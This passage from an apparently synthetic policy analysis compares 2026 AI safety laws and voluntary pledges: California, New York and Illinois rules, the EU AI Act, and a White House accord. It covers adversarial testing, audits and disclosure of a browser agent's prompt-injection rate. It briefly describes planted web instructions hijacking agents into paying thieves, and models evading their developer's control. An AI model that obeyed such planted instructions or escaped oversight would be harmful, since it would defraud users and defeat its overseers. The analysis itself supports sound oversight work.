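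A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Most of the attacks a business worries about are far smaller.

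The definition excludes information that anyone could get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't exclude a dangerous answer merely because a competitor's model also gives it. This baseline is stricter than the one in Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale, which allows comparisons with competitors' models.

The California law requires a developer's framework to cover the use of third parties to test whether safeguards work, but it does not specify any attack, number of attempts or success rate. It comes closest to naming a class of attack when it requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury.

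New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. That may give New York a better argument against a vague framework. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley.

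### The Illinois audit

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor decides whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with the duties on frameworks and disclosure. These include the duty to follow its own framework, so the auditor largely checks whether the company has kept its own commitments.

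If a company promises in its framework that outside testers will attack every new agent with planted instructions, the auditor has to find out whether they did. The auditor has little to check if the company promises only "appropriate testing". Because a company can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework, a cautious one has a reason to promise less.

Auditors get all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make them read these on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The act does not mention querying the model or inspecting its weights. An auditor who wanted to rerun an attack would have to argue that the model is one of the necessary materials, and the developer might disagree.

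The act prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. It does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, although Brundage and colleagues worry that relying heavily on one developer for income threatens an auditor's independence.

The auditor's report must describe the methods used, any material departures from the rules, and the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows. State officials can also request the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. A reader in 2028 may therefore learn that a company followed its testing procedure without learning how often the attacks succeeded.

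### Standards and registration for auditors

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but in September 2026 Krywko found no accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws that may help create one. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

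Virginia is at an earlier stage, with HB 797 directing a legislative commission to study how the state could license such organisations and to recommend a bill. The coalition campaigns for these laws and advised on some of them, so its optimism about them deserves some caution. Registration can exclude unqualified firms, but it will not make audits comparable unless the working groups also agree on what auditors must test.

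### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the only one of these instruments in force that explicitly requires adversarial testing. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have this status if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

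Annex XI requires providers to document their evaluation results and, where applicable, describe internal or external red teaming in detail. They have to give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, if it asks, but they don't have to publish it. Article 53 also entitles other businesses that build on a model to information that gives them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations.

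The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to make their safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. They also agree to let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories send a full report on each model to the AI Office, but publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

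Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the developer interface or, if necessary, the source code. It can also require new safeguards, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU Act with the California and New York laws as rules about assessment and disclosure, and treats independent verification as Illinois's addition. But an Illinois auditor may see only documents, while the Commission has an express power to test the model. The main weakness of the European system is that buyers may never see the results.

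### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "morally binding" agreement with four layers of control. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the text at length. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, with an internal team making sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the companies' terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

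The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies accepted the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary. They set no date for an auditor to finish, so a company could meet the auditor part of the December deadline by signing a contract.

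As in a SOC 2 examination, a control could pass the audit and still stop few attacks. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says that models should not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent do this, so an auditor would have grounds to test for it if the company agreed to include it in the audit.

### Government access before release

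The other voluntary arrangement began with the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that agencies measure models' cyber abilities with classified benchmarks, and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the arrangement covers.

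Those benchmarks address how much damage a model could do, not how easily an attacker could take control of it. A model with limited capabilities might therefore never qualify for review, even if it follows every instruction an attacker plants.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. By then OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, and Google had given the government early access to a cyber model (Forlini, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to release the text. Some secrecy about the benchmarks is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass them. Hiding the rules on who takes part and what happens after a bad result is harder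 to justify. Because the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, developers can't be confident that they could refuse to take part without consequences.

### Liability for false safety statements

California and Illinois prohibit false statements in nearly identical words. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer must meet both conditions, so sincerely believing the results of a careless test may not be enough.

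If a developer writes that testers found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, but its own red team has privately reported one, the statement would probably break the law because it is false and concerns a safeguard against a possible catastrophe. If the testers had instead found a method that worked on nearly every task, the statement might be literally true but misleading. A claim that a model is "more robust than before" would be much harder to challenge because it commits the company to so little. The laws therefore make precise claims riskier than vague ones, unless they also require precision.

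SB 53's penalties are small for companies of this size. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is 0.01%, while the EU's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of $300 million. However, the EU fine for misleading information applies to answers to the Commission's formal requests, not to launch posts.

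In both American states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A customer who relied on a false claim would have to sue under other law, such as contract or consumer protection law, which both acts leave in place. The White House accord sets no penalty for breaking it. But the US Federal Trade Commission has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive trade practices, and could try the same argument against a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one.

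### Would a developer have to disclose a browser agent's injection rate?

A large developer might sell a browser agent and know that planted web pages take control of it in 10% of test scenarios. The three states would require it to publish something only if it had assessed this weakness as a catastrophic risk. The weakness could conceivably qualify, since an instruction planted on a popular website might make a million agents each pay a thief just over $1,000, for a total above $1 billion. Lawyers could argue over whether a million thefts are a single incident. Even if they are, the developer would have to publish only a summary of its assessment and results, and could write that injection risk was "low after mitigation" without giving the 10% figure.

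In the EU, the Commission could ask for the figure or measure it, provided that the test concerns the model's systemic risks. A business that builds its own agent on the model could argue under Article 53 that susceptibility to injection is a limitation it needs to understand. This is the insurer's best argument if it builds its own email assistant, but the article doesn't specifically require an injection rate, and the provider might offer a general warning instead. Article 15 is more specific. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that price life insurance, to guard against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An ordinary browser agent is not high-risk merely because it reads web pages.

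Under the accord, the 10% figure might reach the company's auditor and board committee, but the company has not promised to publish it. The known terms of the early government access arrangement do not cover it either. None of these instruments clearly requires the developer to tell customers about it. Anthropic went beyond what any of them requires when it published its browser results.

### Flexible rules and named tests

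Legislators have good reason not to name specific attack tests in statutes, because the tests go out of date quickly. A statute that named the July 2026 version of the Gray Swan injection benchmark would have required an obsolete test by September. Developers could also train against a fixed list of attacks until they passed. A legal pass mark based on known attacks would have certified most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Flexible duties allow different tests for different products, such as a chat app and an agent that can spend money.

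But flexible rules leave most of the decisions to the company being examined. Desai argues that two developers could fulfil the accord with assessments of vastly different rigour. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act*, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could agree on a model's injection rate and still disagree about whether the model meets that standard.

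A law could avoid both problems by specifying what developers must report and leaving the choice of test attacks to a body that can update them. For a browser agent, the developer would have to report the share of test scenarios in which an attack succeeded, along with the test conditions. The existing revenue threshold would spare small companies the cost of complying.

Someone other than the developer would still have to choose the scenarios, since a developer that picked easy ones could fill in every field and look safe. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body, which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, modelled on the organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. A body run by developers would have the same conflict of interest as those who drafted the jailbreak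 severity scale. California's working groups could be more independent if buyers and security researchers have real influence in them.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, ways to tell affected parties about failed checks, and a duty to fix what testers find. A reporting rule would meet only some of these needs. It would not require a developer to repair an agent with a 10% breach rate, but the insurer could see that rate and ask a competitor for its rate before signing a contract.
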